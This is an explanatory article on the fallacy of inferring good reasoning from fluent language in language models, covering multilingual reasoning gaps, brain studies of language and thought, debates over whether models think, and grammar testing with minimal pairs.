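# The language-thought conflation fallacy: why fluency in a language does not show that a language model can think well in it

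## What the fallacy says and where it comes from

The language-thought conflation fallacy is the inference that whatever uses language well must also think well. It matters for language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because they write well enough to pass for people whether or not they reason well. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues named the fallacy for these systems in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, a 2023 preprint published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2024. Eojin Kang and Juae Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, applied the term to models that work in many languages, where the fallacy supports the further belief that a model does everything best in the language it writes best, usually English.

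A word problem in Swahili shows what can go wrong. The Doubtfire sisters are driving home with 7 kittens from an animal shelter when their mother rings to say that their two house cats have had kittens. Patchy has had three times as many as the sisters adopted, and Trixie has had 12. How many kittens does the family have now? The answer is 7 + 21 + 12 = 40, but OpenAI's model gpt-oss-20b answered 55. Deokhyung Kang and Hyounghun Kim (2026) printed both its answer and the working that came before in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*. The model took Patchy's litter to be three times Trixie's 12, then correctly added 7 + 36 + 12. The working goes back and forth over what the Swahili means, and at one point has Doubtfire's sister running a home for stray cats. The reply shows none of this uncertainty and, apart from the odd word "kitten-children", is a short, tidy piece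 of arithmetic.

That reply is in English, so it is no evidence of how well gpt-oss-20b writes Swahili. But models of this kind tend to answer in the language of the question, and a Swahili speaker who got a fluent Swahili reply ending in the same 55 would have no more warning than a reader of the English one.

### How a language model learns, and from which languages

A language model is a program that predicts text. During training, it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the error, and repeats this across a large part of the web. Developers usually then train the model further on narrower material, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. To write,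 the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

Nothing in this procedure is specific to one language. A model becomes multilingual when its training text contains several languages and the same parameters have to predict all of them. The languages' shares of that text are extremely unequal, though. *Latxa* (Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a family of models for Basque, reports that English makes up 46% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which developers draw much of their training text. Spanish ranks fifth with 4.6% and Basque 52nd with 0.035%, so the archive contains about 1,300 times as much English as Basque.

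Researchers call a language high-resource when there is plenty of text for training models and low-resource when there is little. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, count English, German, Spanish, Arabic, Japanese and Korean as high-resource, Thai and Bengali as mid-resource, and Swahili and Telugu as low-resource. These labels are coarse, since Korean and Arabic are in the same class as English but make up 0.76% and 0.68% of Common Crawl, according to figures cited by Eojin Kang and Juae Kim. Still, the classes correspond to large differences in results. On the same 125 school-level maths problems, Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 96.5% correct in English and 29.3% in Swahili.

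Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b are reasoning models, which means that their developers trained them to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The text of those steps, called the reasoning trace, need not be in the user's language. According to Kang and colleagues, a model that is asked a question in Swahili typically works out its meaning in English, reasons in English, and only then writes its answer in Swahili. Any fluency the user sees comes from that last step. It is little evidence of how well the model understood the question or reasoned about it, and most users never look at the trace.

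### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two quite different meanings of "good at language". One is formal linguistic competence, which is getting the form of a language right. It involves knowing which strings could be words, how parts of words combine, which words fit which slots, and how words make up a sentence. A writer who puts "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep" shows formal competence by making the verb agree with "dogs" instead of the nearer noun, "bedroom".

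Functional linguistic competence is using language to do things in the world. It draws on abilities that are not specific to language, and the paper lists four: reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as a story or conversation unfolds, and social understanding. For example, "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" is grammatical, but to judge that it is a sensible thing to tell someone, the speaker also needs to know the rules about bars and apply them to the listener's age. The case for treating the two competences as separate abilities comes from brain research, which has found that the areas that handle language do not handle arithmetic or logic.

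Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and how they combine into the meaning of a sentence, as part of formal competence. They count general knowledge about the things words refer to as part of functional competence. Formal competence covers comprehension as well as production, which complicates the kitten problem. The model failed to work out what a Swahili sentence meant and then did its sums correctly, so its failure was arguably one of formal competence, in reading Swahili. Fluency, the production of grammatical and natural text, is the visible sign of formal competence, but it doesn't prove that a model has all of formal competence, let alone any functional competence.

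### Two fallacies, one claim

Mahowald and colleagues describe two fallacies. The first, "good at language -> good at thought", is to assume that a system that produces long, coherent text must also have rich knowledge and reasoning. The second, "bad at thought -> bad at language", is to assume that a system that reasons badly must also be a bad model of language.

Write L for "good at language" and T for "good at thought". The fallacies are then

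L → T  and  not-T → not-L.

The two claims are contrapositives, so they are true or false together. Both rule out only one combination, L with not-T, so a single system that is fluent but reasons poorly refutes both.

Why count them separately, if they are one claim? Because different people use them, usually against each other. Enthusiasts see the fluent text and conclude that the model is intelligent. Critics see the failures of common sense and conclude that the model has nothing to teach anyone about human language. The two camps share a premise and disagree about which end of it to pull. (The match is not quite perfect. "Good at language" describes what a system can do, while "a good model of language" describes its use to linguists, and a system might write perfectly by means that shed no light on how people do it. The contrapositive holds only if both phrases mean the same thing.)

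As a counterexample to the idea that fluent language shows good thinking, language researchers writing in The Conversation gave GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, an unfinished sentence about why peanut butter and feathers taste great together. GPT-3's completion was that both have a nutty flavour and that the smoothness of the peanut butter helps to offset the texture of the feather. The English is perfect, but the example is weaker evidence of bad thinking than it looks, because the prompt assumes that the combination tastes good and plenty of people would play along. One silly sentence cannot show that a system reasons badly in general, which would take the systematic testing that Mahowald and colleagues themselves insist on.

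A solid counterexample would show that not every fluent system thinks well, but it would not show that none does. People who have just learned to distrust fluency easily slide from the first claim to the second. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two opposite errors: inferring a humanlike mind from fluent, reassuring prose, and inferring from next-word prediction that a model has no access to meaning at all. According to the paper, current models show substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, including multistep reasoning. Finding out whether a given model reasons well requires testing its reasoning.

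There is also a weaker claim that the logic leaves untouched. Fluency might not prove good thinking and still be evidence for it. How strong the evidence is depends on a ratio:

P(fluent | thinks well) / P(fluent | thinks badly).

If good and bad thinkers are equally likely to be fluent, fluency is no evidence of good thinking. Among people, a long, coherent, relevant argument is presumably strong evidence, because someone who cannot follow such an argument can seldom produce one. Training on next-word prediction makes language models fluent whether they reason well or badly, so their fluency is weaker evidence. How much weaker has to be measured, and may differ by language and task.

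### Where the mistake comes from

In everyday conversation, the inference mostly works. People say "Not all birds can fly" because they know something about birds, and "Would you give me a ride, please?" because they want a ride. Listeners effortlessly infer a speaker's beliefs and goals from each full sentence they hear. Until recently, every fluent speaker anyone had met was a person, so this habit rarely caused mistakes.

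Philosophers treated language as a criterion for thought long before there were computers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon et al., 2026) traces this back to Descartes, who held that the apt use of words or other signs was the only reliable outward mark of thought. He allowed that a machine might utter particular words in response to a trigger, but he thought it could not arrange words to suit the endless variety of circumstances that people can. His position is more careful than the fallacy because it relies on the range of situations a speaker can handle, and grammatical sentences alone would not have met that standard.

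In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether a computer could do well in an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing chose conversation because question and answer could introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and his sample questions include a chess position with mate in one. Answering that question correctly involves playing a little chess, so what is now called the Turing test was meant to test more than fluent prose. Freire and colleagues also point out that Turing did not claim that passing it was logically sufficient for thought. Popular accounts of the test tend to leave out both points. Mahowald and colleagues attribute the fallacy to the test's popularity, together with everyday conversation.

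Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with recent systems. Participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then picked the one they thought was human. With instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time, so participants chose it more often than they chose the real person. Llama-3.1-405B, with the same instructions, won 56%. GPT-4o, which served as a baseline, won 21%, and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won 23%. These two scored about the same even though GPT-4o can write working code and solve algebra problems and ELIZA can do neither. The test therefore measures how human a system sounds over five minutes, which is at best loosely connected with how well it can think.

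Joseph Weizenbaum built the chatbot ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966. It uses simple rules, described in Weizenbaum (1966), *ELIZA*, that take a typed sentence apart whenever certain key words appear in it. In an exchange recounted in Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, a woman types that her boyfriend made her come, and the program returns her sentence with the pronouns switched. This was enough to make people want to be alone with the program, according to the title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*. Researchers now use "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to read more understanding into a program than its mechanism justifies.

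Modern models do far more than switch pronouns, so it is unclear whether the ELIZA effect carries over to them. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think there is an important difference: the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but persists with a modern model. Freire and colleagues reply that an impression can persist without being right, and that better performance might simply make the ELIZA effect stronger. That seems correct, but it leaves open how much of the impression is accurate for newer systems, and talking to them is a poor way to find out.

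The best-known recent case is LaMDA, a conversational system from Google. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the *Washington Post* that the company had suspended him after he raised concerns that LaMDA had become sentient. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, reported Google's account that it had investigated the claim, found it baseless, and put Lemoine on paid leave for leaking confidential information and other conduct. AI researchers who disagreed about most other things agreed that Lemoine was wrong. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the claim "nonsense on stilts". Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, saw it as a sign of how readily people conflate creativity, intelligence and consciousness, a warning that also applies to discussions of the fallacy. Lemoine inferred feelings from eloquent text about feelings,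 which is a bigger leap than inferring good reasoning from eloquent text, because a system could reason very well without feeling anything.

People make a related mistake about each other. Listeners often take those with a foreign accent to be less intelligent, as the researchers in The Conversation point out, and such speakers are less likely to get jobs for which they are qualified. Speakers of low-prestige dialects (Southern English in the United States, for example), deaf people who sign and people who stutter meet similar prejudice. The listener's inference is "bad at language -> bad at thought", the reverse of "bad at thought -> bad at language". It is equivalent to "good at thought -> good at language", the converse of the claim about fluent machines, so a fluent system that reasons badly does not refute it. A good thinker who is not fluent does, and anyone who has worked in a second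 language has probably met several. Full language-thought conflation includes both the claim about machines and its converse, because it treats the two skills as one ability. It is therefore a mistake either to trust a multilingual model's reasoning because its Basque is elegant or to dismiss that reasoning because its Basque is clumsy.

### Three inferences about language models

Applied to models that work in many languages, the fallacy splits into three inferences:

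1. The model is fluent, so it thinks well.
2. The model is fluent in language L, so it reasons well in L.
3. The model is most fluent in English, so it is best at everything in English.

The inference from fluency to thought in general and the inference from fluency in a particular language to good thinking in that language can fail independently. Mahowald and colleagues found that the models of 2023 and early 2024 had formal competence in English close to the human level but patchy functional competence, which counts against the first inference. A model that reasons very well in English is not a counterexample to the first inference, but it could be a counterexample to the second if it wrote good Swahili and kept getting Swahili problems wrong that it solves in English.

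To establish such a case, someone has to measure both the writing and the reasoning in the same language. Low scores alone are not enough. Qwen3-4B's 29.3% in Swahili shows that the model is unreliable on Swahili questions, but Kang and colleagues did not grade its Swahili prose. If the prose is as poor as the results, nobody has been misled by fluency.

The inference about English compares languages, so a single task on which a model did better in Korean than in English would refute it, even if the model did well in both. Eojin Kang and Juae Kim connected this belief to the fallacy, arguing that the conflation has shaped research on how models carry abilities from one language to another. They extended the original idea, which concerned whether a system thinks well, to the question of which language it thinks best in. Their argument does not apply to everyone who prefers English. Some researchers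 prefer it because models score higher in English on many benchmarks, as Kang and Kim acknowledge. Relying on measured results is not a fallacy, though it may stretch those results too far. Kang and Kim object that recalling a fact depends on whether the training text contained it, and in which language. If a fact about Korea appears on many Korean web pages and hardly any English ones, a model may recall it more reliably when asked in Korean. They tested this possibility with exam questions in Chinese, Korean and Arabic.

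## Language and thought in the human brain, and what follows for machines

All of these inferences, including the one about English, would be safer if language and thought were a single ability. According to the brain research that Mahowald and colleagues rely on, they are not a single ability in people. Others have since used the same research to argue that language models cannot think at all, which is a much bigger claim than the experiments support.

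### What brain scans show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, which rises a few seconds after nearby nerve cells become active. To see whether two abilities use the same brain areas, researchers find the areas that respond when people use one ability, then check whether those areas also respond when people use the other. For language, participants typically read sentences and lists of made-up words. Both tasks involve looking at letters and paying attention, so an area that responds more to the sentences presumably processes their grammar or meaning.

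The areas that pass this test lie in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, and many researchers call them the language network. They respond when people listen to, read or produce sentences. According to Mahowald and colleagues, they do not respond when people do arithmetic, follow computer code, listen to music or work out what someone else is thinking.

Logic is a harder test because an argument looks much like an ordinary paragraph. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned people during three kinds of puzzle. In the first, participants saw a list of numbers turn into another list (5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7) and had to guess the rule. For comparison, the researchers then told them the rule and asked them to apply it. The second used syllogisms, which ran forwards in the easy version (a large block is never yellow, this block is large,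 so it isn't yellow) and backwards in the hard one (this block is yellow, so it isn't large). In the third, participants looked for the odd one out among geometric patterns. The table shows how much more the language network responded in the more demanding half of each comparison, in percent change of the fMRI signal.

| Comparison | Extra response | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences against made-up words | 1.55 | < 0.0001 |
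| Guessing a rule against applying it | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard against easy syllogisms | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard against easy patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Guessing a rule did raise activity in the language network, but only slightly. The network responded strongly to easy and hard syllogisms alike, about as strongly as to ordinary sentences. Kean and colleagues attribute this to reading, which is plausible. But subtracting the response to easy syllogisms from the response to hard ones removes everything they share, including any simple deduction. The comparison therefore shows that harder deduction puts no extra load on the language network, but not that the easy step from "large" to "not yellow" happens somewhere else.

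The puzzles also differed in which areas they engaged outside the language network. Guessing rules and comparing patterns engaged the multiple demand network, a set of areas active in many kinds of difficult task. Hard syllogisms engaged other frontal and parietal areas but not this network. "Good at thought" is therefore imprecise even for people, since someone could presumably lose one kind of reasoning and keep another.

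### What patients show

A brain scan shows which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. Hope Kean told PsyPost, in *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*, that studying patients with brain damage lets researchers ask the stronger, causal question of whether reasoning needs an intact language system. The most informative patients have global aphasia, in which massive damage to the left hemisphere, often from a stroke, destroys nearly all ability to produce or understand language. The MIT neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko told Scientific American that researchers have to give these patients all instructions without words. Some of them can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect and navigate complicated social situations.

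Kean and colleagues tested two people with severe aphasia, S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50. Both scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar and had marked trouble working out who did what to whom in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet S.A. worked out 19 of 25 number-list rules and G.S. 39 of 40, in line with healthy participants. On a standard test of completing a grid of patterns, they solved 25 and 26 of 30 problems, roughly two standard deviations above the average for their ages. G.S. drew a rule to show that he had found it.

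Even two patients can refute the claim that logical reasoning needs grammar, because if it did, nobody without grammar could reason logically. Kean and colleagues chose patients with severe aphasia because someone with a milder case might be reasoning with whatever language was left.

Fedorenko and colleagues had already drawn the general conclusion in a June 2024 *Nature* article, "Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought". They write that language "only reflects, rather than gives rise to, the signature sophistication of human cognition". MIT News, in *What is language for*, presents the article as answering no to the old question of whether people need language to think.

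This goes a little further than the evidence from the patients. S.A. and G.S. had spoken normally for more than forty years before their injuries, so their cases cannot show whether someone who never had a language would learn to reason as well. Kean and colleagues say that their results do not cover learning in childhood. Test scores may also miss things that matter to the patient. Nautilus describes a woman named Phillips who developed global aphasia and, for several months, lost her inner monologue and with it her normal way of processing her own thoughts. Someone in that condition might do well on pattern grids and still disagree that her thinking was unaffected.

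Evidence from global aphasia also doesn't refute the inference from "good at language" to "good at thought", because it shows that people can think without language. A counterexample would be someone who speaks well and thinks badly. The closest case that Mahowald and colleagues offer is semantic dementia, a degenerative disease in which people can still speak but lose their knowledge of the world. They may no longer know that pumpkins are typically orange, and they fail even when the test uses pictures, so the trouble isn't with finding words. This is a fairly good human counterpart to a fluent model with poor factual knowledge, but not to a fluent model that knows plenty and reasons badly.

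### What the critics dispute

Some neuroscientists doubt that there is a single language network. Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, call the idea "a misconception". They argue that using language involves memory, attention, tone of voice, gestures and guesses about what the speaker wants, and therefore areas across much of the brain, including some deep below its surface. They add that comparing sentences with made-up words is better at finding areas that deal with grammar than areas that deal with word meaning.

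Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, say that the method for identifying the language network is circular, because researchers define the network by its response to language and then test whether the same areas are selective for language. They also object to averaging over many different sentences and many small patches of brain, which they think hides activity elsewhere. They suggest that if the network really were separate, one could cut it out, keep it in a vat and feed it text, and it would still understand, which they find implausible.

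The charge of circularity looks weak. Areas chosen because they respond more strongly to sentences than to made-up words could also respond to arithmetic, but they don't. Researchers can also find the network without a language task, by looking for areas whose activity rises and falls together. In one experiment in *Situating the left-lateralized language network*, researchers did this separately for each of five people and found a candidate language network in all five.

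However, subtraction finds only what is special to language. An area that works equally hard on sentences and on made-up words drops out of the comparison, even if nobody could understand a sentence without it. Fedorenko's side would not really dispute this. Kean and colleagues write that the language network must constantly interact with the systems for knowledge and reasoning, because people need something to talk about. Much of the disagreement is about how much to call "language". Forkel and Hagoort include the listener's inference that "It is cold in here" is a request to close the window, while Mahowald and colleagues would class most of that inference as functional competence.

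A different objection is that scans measuring blood flow take seconds to respond, so they are poorly suited to detecting fast brain activity. In a 2024 letter, *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences*, Murphy and Woolnough argue that the network varies from place to place and runs on fast grammatical inferences, though they accept Fedorenko's view that one region towards the back of the temporal lobe may be its least replaceable part. Electrodes inside the skull detect fast activity much better, and Woolnough, Donos and colleagues (2023) used them in *Spatiotemporally distributed frontotemporal networks for sentence reading* to follow brain activity in patients as they read. Kean and colleagues accept that such recordings might one day show language areas briefly taking part in reasoning. The scanning results would then need qualifying, but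 this would not change the fact that S.A. and G.S. solved their puzzles.

### Hard cases for the distinction

Some skills may be hard to classify as either language or thought, even if the brain separates the two fairly cleanly. For example, the fact that pumpkins are orange could be part of the meaning of "pumpkin" or general knowledge about pumpkins. Mahowald and colleagues count word meaning as formal competence and general knowledge as functional competence. Shain, Kean and colleagues found that areas throughout the language network respond to both word meaning and grammar, which gives some support for grouping them together. A practical test for people is to replace the words with pictures. If a patient cannot choose the right colour for a drawing of a pumpkin, the problem extends beyond language.

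But this test moves almost everything anyone knows about pumpkins to the functional side. Little remains of the word's meaning except that it is a noun, has a plural, and names that thing. The test can't be applied to a model that takes only text. Such a model has learned all it knows about pumpkins from the words that appear around "pumpkin", and whoever writes a question about their colour largely decides whether it tests vocabulary or knowledge.

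Understanding implied meaning is also hard to classify as a formal or functional skill. Mahowald and colleagues borrow an example from Wittgenstein, the single word "Water!", which might come from someone dying of thirst, a hiker warning a friend about a hidden stream or an impatient diner. To know which, a listener has to work out what the speaker wants. Brain areas for reasoning about other minds are more active when people interpret jokes, sarcasm and indirect requests, which suggests that these are functional skills. But the language network contributes as well, so Mahowald and colleagues class some kinds of implied meaning as formal and others as functional. The models they reviewed were good at metaphors and polite lies but limited at sarcasm and at completing jokes. Mahowald and colleagues leave open whether the kinds that models handle well are those that the language network supports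 in people. If they are not, the division between formal and functional skills in people would be a poor guide to what is difficult for models.

According to Mahowald and colleagues, language models are sensitive to the correct form of sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but can struggle to draw inferences from them. Given that sentence and the fact that the syntax has improved, a model may fail to conclude that the semantics has too. The researchers take this as an example of formal competence without functional competence.

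By their own definitions, though, it may be nothing of the kind. Sentence meaning belongs to formal competence, and what this sentence means is that an improvement in one thing brings an improvement in the other. A speaker who doesn't see that hasn't understood the construction. On this reading the model has a gap in its formal competence, in the part that concerns meaning. The other possibility is that the model understands the sentence and cannot take a single logical step. One could tell the two apart by putting the same premise in plainer words, such as "whenever the syntax improves, the semantics improves". If the model then draws the conclusion, its logic was fine and the construction was the problem. (Brain scans do not help here. The step is about as simple as an easy syllogism, and the comparison that Kean and colleagues made cannot separate easy syllogisms from reading.)

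So the distinction is clear for verb agreement and long multiplication, which fall on opposite sides of it, but less clear when meaning is involved. It is a reason to test skills separately, though it can't always be used to tell which skill a given mistake belongs to.

### Riley's argument that language models cannot think

In November 2025 Benjamin Riley, the founder of a venture called Cognitive Resonance, brought the brain evidence to a wide audience with an essay in The Verge. The essay soon had praise from the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Alison Gopnik, and a US federal court cited it within days, according to rollofthedice2, in *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply on Substack. The argument, put together from the passages that Landymore, in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, and beSpacific, in *Large language mistake*, quote, goes like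 this:

1. Human thinking is largely independent of human language.
2. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the rest are, at their core, models of language.
3. So they "emulate the communicative function of language" and not thinking, however many data centres companies build.

The premise about people is roughly right, at least for adults and for the tasks that researchers have tried. People who can still reason after losing their language show that thought does not require language. But Riley needs to show that learning from language is not enough to produce thought, and cases of aphasia cannot show that. Similarly, the fact that many people learn chess without books does not show that chess cannot be learned from books.

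Language models learn mostly from text, but they don't necessarily learn only what the brain's language network does, because text contains far more than grammar. People write down sums, proofs, diagnoses, legal arguments and explanations of why a car won't start. A program that has to predict what comes after "17 × 24 =" and many other multiplication problems can memorize the common ones, but for the rest it needs some way of multiplying, or something close to one. Predicting the last line of a proof creates a similar, though less clear-cut, need for reasoning.

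In reply, rollofthedice2 mainly argues that language and thought can use separate systems in the brain without being separate in text. The argument relies on the word "reflects" in the *Nature* article, since a reflection has to share some structure with whatever it reflects. That seems right, but rollofthedice2 then moves too quickly from the claim that text encodes reasoning to the claim that a system that can process text can reason. A system may fail to learn what its training text encodes. Mahowald and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could multiply small numbers but went wrong on large ones, despite all the arithmetic on the web. Riley's conclusion could have been true of any particular model, but brain scans can't establish it.

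By the time Riley wrote, it was also misleading to describe these systems as only predicting text. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, companies have trained reasoning models on whether their answers are right. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, describes the method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a piece of code, and a program checks the result. A well-written solution with a wrong answer gets no reward. Training makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that led to correct results, whether or not a person has ever written it.

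Riley also argues that a person without language can still think and fall in love, whereas a language model without language is nothing. That is true, but as rollofthedice2 answers, a brain without neural activity can't do much either. So we can't tell what a system can do just from what it is made of.

Riley also makes a much narrower claim, which rollofthedice2 quotes: "scaling up linguistic data will not be sufficient to deliver omniscient robots". This could well be true. Mahowald and colleagues had observed something similar, that functional competence improved less steadily than grammar as models grew, and that developers had turned to more specialised training as a result. But Riley's narrower claim is only about adding more text, and developers no longer rely on that alone.

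### Mathematics proved by AI in 2026

Some achievements in mathematics are good evidence of thinking in a language model, because fluency alone could not produce them. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine, in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, reports that the model did it in one shot. Some researchers suspect that such successes depend heavily on the ordinary software that often surrounds a model and checks its work. Quanta's reporter asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether the proof had relied on any such software, such as the proof-checking program Lean, and he said it had all come from the model's own chain of reasoning.

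Later that year OpenAI announced an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Many mathematicians criticised the announcement, according to the introduction to *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, an essay by the sociologist Harry Collins. But the unit distance proof would be enough on its own to show that the system had learned more than how to sound like a mathematician, because solving an open problem takes a proof that holds at every step, and elegant writing cannot make up for a step that fails.

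If finding a new proof counts as reasoning, results like this refute the claim that language models can only emulate communication. But Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta that such models do something closer to "approximate retrieval", stitching together pieces of worked examples they have absorbed. Kambhampati's group found that replacing a model's correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not hurt its performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University had earlier found that rows of dots could help a model in place of written steps. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that reasoning models are more accurate but doubts that the text they write faithfully describes how they reach their answers.

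These are good reasons not to treat a trace as a transcript of thought, but they are weak evidence that no reasoning happens. If a model can reach the right answer when its trace is only a row of dots, then, as Arthur concludes, the text is separable from the computation. Language and thought would then be separable in machines too, but this does little to support Riley's view, since it would mean that a language model does something besides language. In any case, functional competence is defined by what a system can do, so retrieval good enough to solve open problems would qualify.

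Mathematics is a special case, because a program can check the answers. Arthur tested a more ordinary task, choosing the best explanation for a pair of events, by giving 160 items to 120 people and eight models. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that Alec's phone rang during a performance. The models tended to reason at greater length on the items that took people longer, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.55 after controlling for item length. People scored 82.5% on the items that the model DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong.

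Arthur takes the shared mistakes as a sign that the models are reasoning and not remembering answers. But some of these mistakes may come from bad official answers. When fewer than half of people choose the official answer out of two, the other answer may be more sensible, and people and models would both be marked wrong for choosing it. The correlations with time are better evidence, although DeepSeek-R1's correlation was not statistically reliably higher than the lowest one, which came from the only model in the group without special training in reasoning.

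In the essay on frontier science, Collins grants machines much more than Riley did, accepting that computers can make discoveries in closed domains such as games and mathematics, including some that people could never make. In Collins's view, though, they cannot join the community of scientists that invents new language for unforeseen problems. Riley similarly said that a model is "forever trapped in the vocabulary" of its training data. A proof about fluids doesn't refute this. But Collins treats the invention of language as essential to discovery, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that language is only a means of passing on finished thoughts.

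### Rothschild's argument that language helps machines think

In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same systems. He treats the development of AI as an enormous experiment in cognitive science, and he finds it most striking that only systems trained extensively on language can reason across many domains. Other systems play board games or recognise faces superbly but can do little else, while a language model can say something sensible about almost anything. Rothschild asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short, a situation few people can have written about before, and it answered that gravity would move the roll towards the lower side.

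Rothschild's explanation is that language compresses information. Half a minute of very poor video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and the whole of *War and Peace* about 3. A sentence keeps what people care about and leaves out the other details that video records, which makes it much easier to predict what happens next. On this view, natural language makes general reasoning computationally feasible, and so works as a medium of thought as well as of communication.

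The result is striking, but it has two possible explanations, and Rothschild's argument depends on which is right. Language models might reason broadly because language is a compact format that is good to think in, or because their training data contain reasoning written down by billions of people. A video of someone frowning at a chessboard shows little of what they are thinking, while a written commentary on the game may contain a lot of it. Separating the two explanations would require a body of text as compact as the web but with the reasoning removed, which nobody has.

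Rothschild counts Fedorenko and colleagues among those who think that language may do much less for cognition. The two positions are closer than they look, because Rothschild's is mainly about how a mind acquires its abilities and theirs is mainly about how an adult brain uses them. Kean and colleagues allow that language can help people learn abstract ideas, and that people can use words, like digits or diagrams, to keep track of an intermediate result while they work on the next step. Mahowald and colleagues point out that children with delayed access to language are late in developing social reasoning, and that adults' grasp of exact numbers depends partly on knowing words for them. The cases of S.A. and G.S. are consistent with the possibility that a person needs language to learn to reason but not afterwards. Rothschild claims only that language models prove that exposure to a great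 deal of text can by itself unlock substantial cognitive abilities, and leaves open how far the same is true of people.

Mahowald and colleagues, whose distinction Riley's argument resembles, never drew Riley's conclusion. "We do not argue that functional linguistic competence is out of reach", they write of models that learn from language. Their reason is that people put so much of their knowledge and reasoning into words. They predict, more modestly, that models which master both competences will need, or at least benefit from, separate machinery for each, as people do, whether engineers build it in or it develops during training. They accept that a system without such a division could in principle behave the same way. Such a division is much easier to investigate in a model than in a brain, because researchers can switch off parts of a model at will and see whether its grammar or its arithmetic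 suffers.

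## Grammar and reasoning measured separately in language models

Researchers learn little from switching off parts of a model unless they can already measure its grammar and its reasoning separately. They usually test grammar with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one feature and only one of which is grammatical. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

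### How to score a minimal pair

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so it also gives one to any whole sentence: multiply the probabilities of the words, each given the words before it. In practice researchers add up logarithms, which ranks sentences in the same order and avoids extremely small numbers:

log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + log P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) + …

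A test might pair "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" with "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". The first five words are the same, so they don't affect the comparison. Suppose the model then gives "are" a probability of 0.20 and "is" 0.04, and gives "on the table" 0.010 after "are" and 0.008 after "is". The remaining words have a probability of 0.20 × 0.010 = 0.0020 in the grammatical sentence and 0.04 × 0.008 = 0.00032 in the ungrammatical one, so the model passes. It would also pass if the difference were much smaller. A model that guesses gets half the pairs right.

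In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must agree with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". A program that only counted neighbouring words would wrongly choose "is", because "cabinet is" is more common than "cabinet are". Mahowald and colleagues give a harder example, "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", with six words between the noun and its verb. Language models handle such sentences well above chance, even when the sentences are nonsense, so they probably don't rely only on which words tend to occur together.

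The standard English collection, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, with each set testing one grammatical phenomenon. One pair contrasts "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" with "Whose should Tonya wear hat?", and another contrasts "The truck has clearly tipped over" with "The truck has ever tipped over". People score 89%, so that is a more sensible target than 100%. Mahowald and colleagues report that a model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears reached 86%.

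Passing a minimal pair is easier than writing well. If a model always writes the likeliest next word, and it writes "are", then it must have given "are" a higher probability than every other word, including "is". But a model can also give "are" a higher probability than "is" when its likeliest word is something absurd. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, proves this for single-token contrasts. BLiMP therefore measures only part of formal competence, and a check on fluency has to use text that the model writes.

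### Grammar comes early in training

Most companies release only finished models. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo 2, and the research group EleutherAI, which developed Pythia, also released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Outsiders can use these to test what the models could do at each stage.

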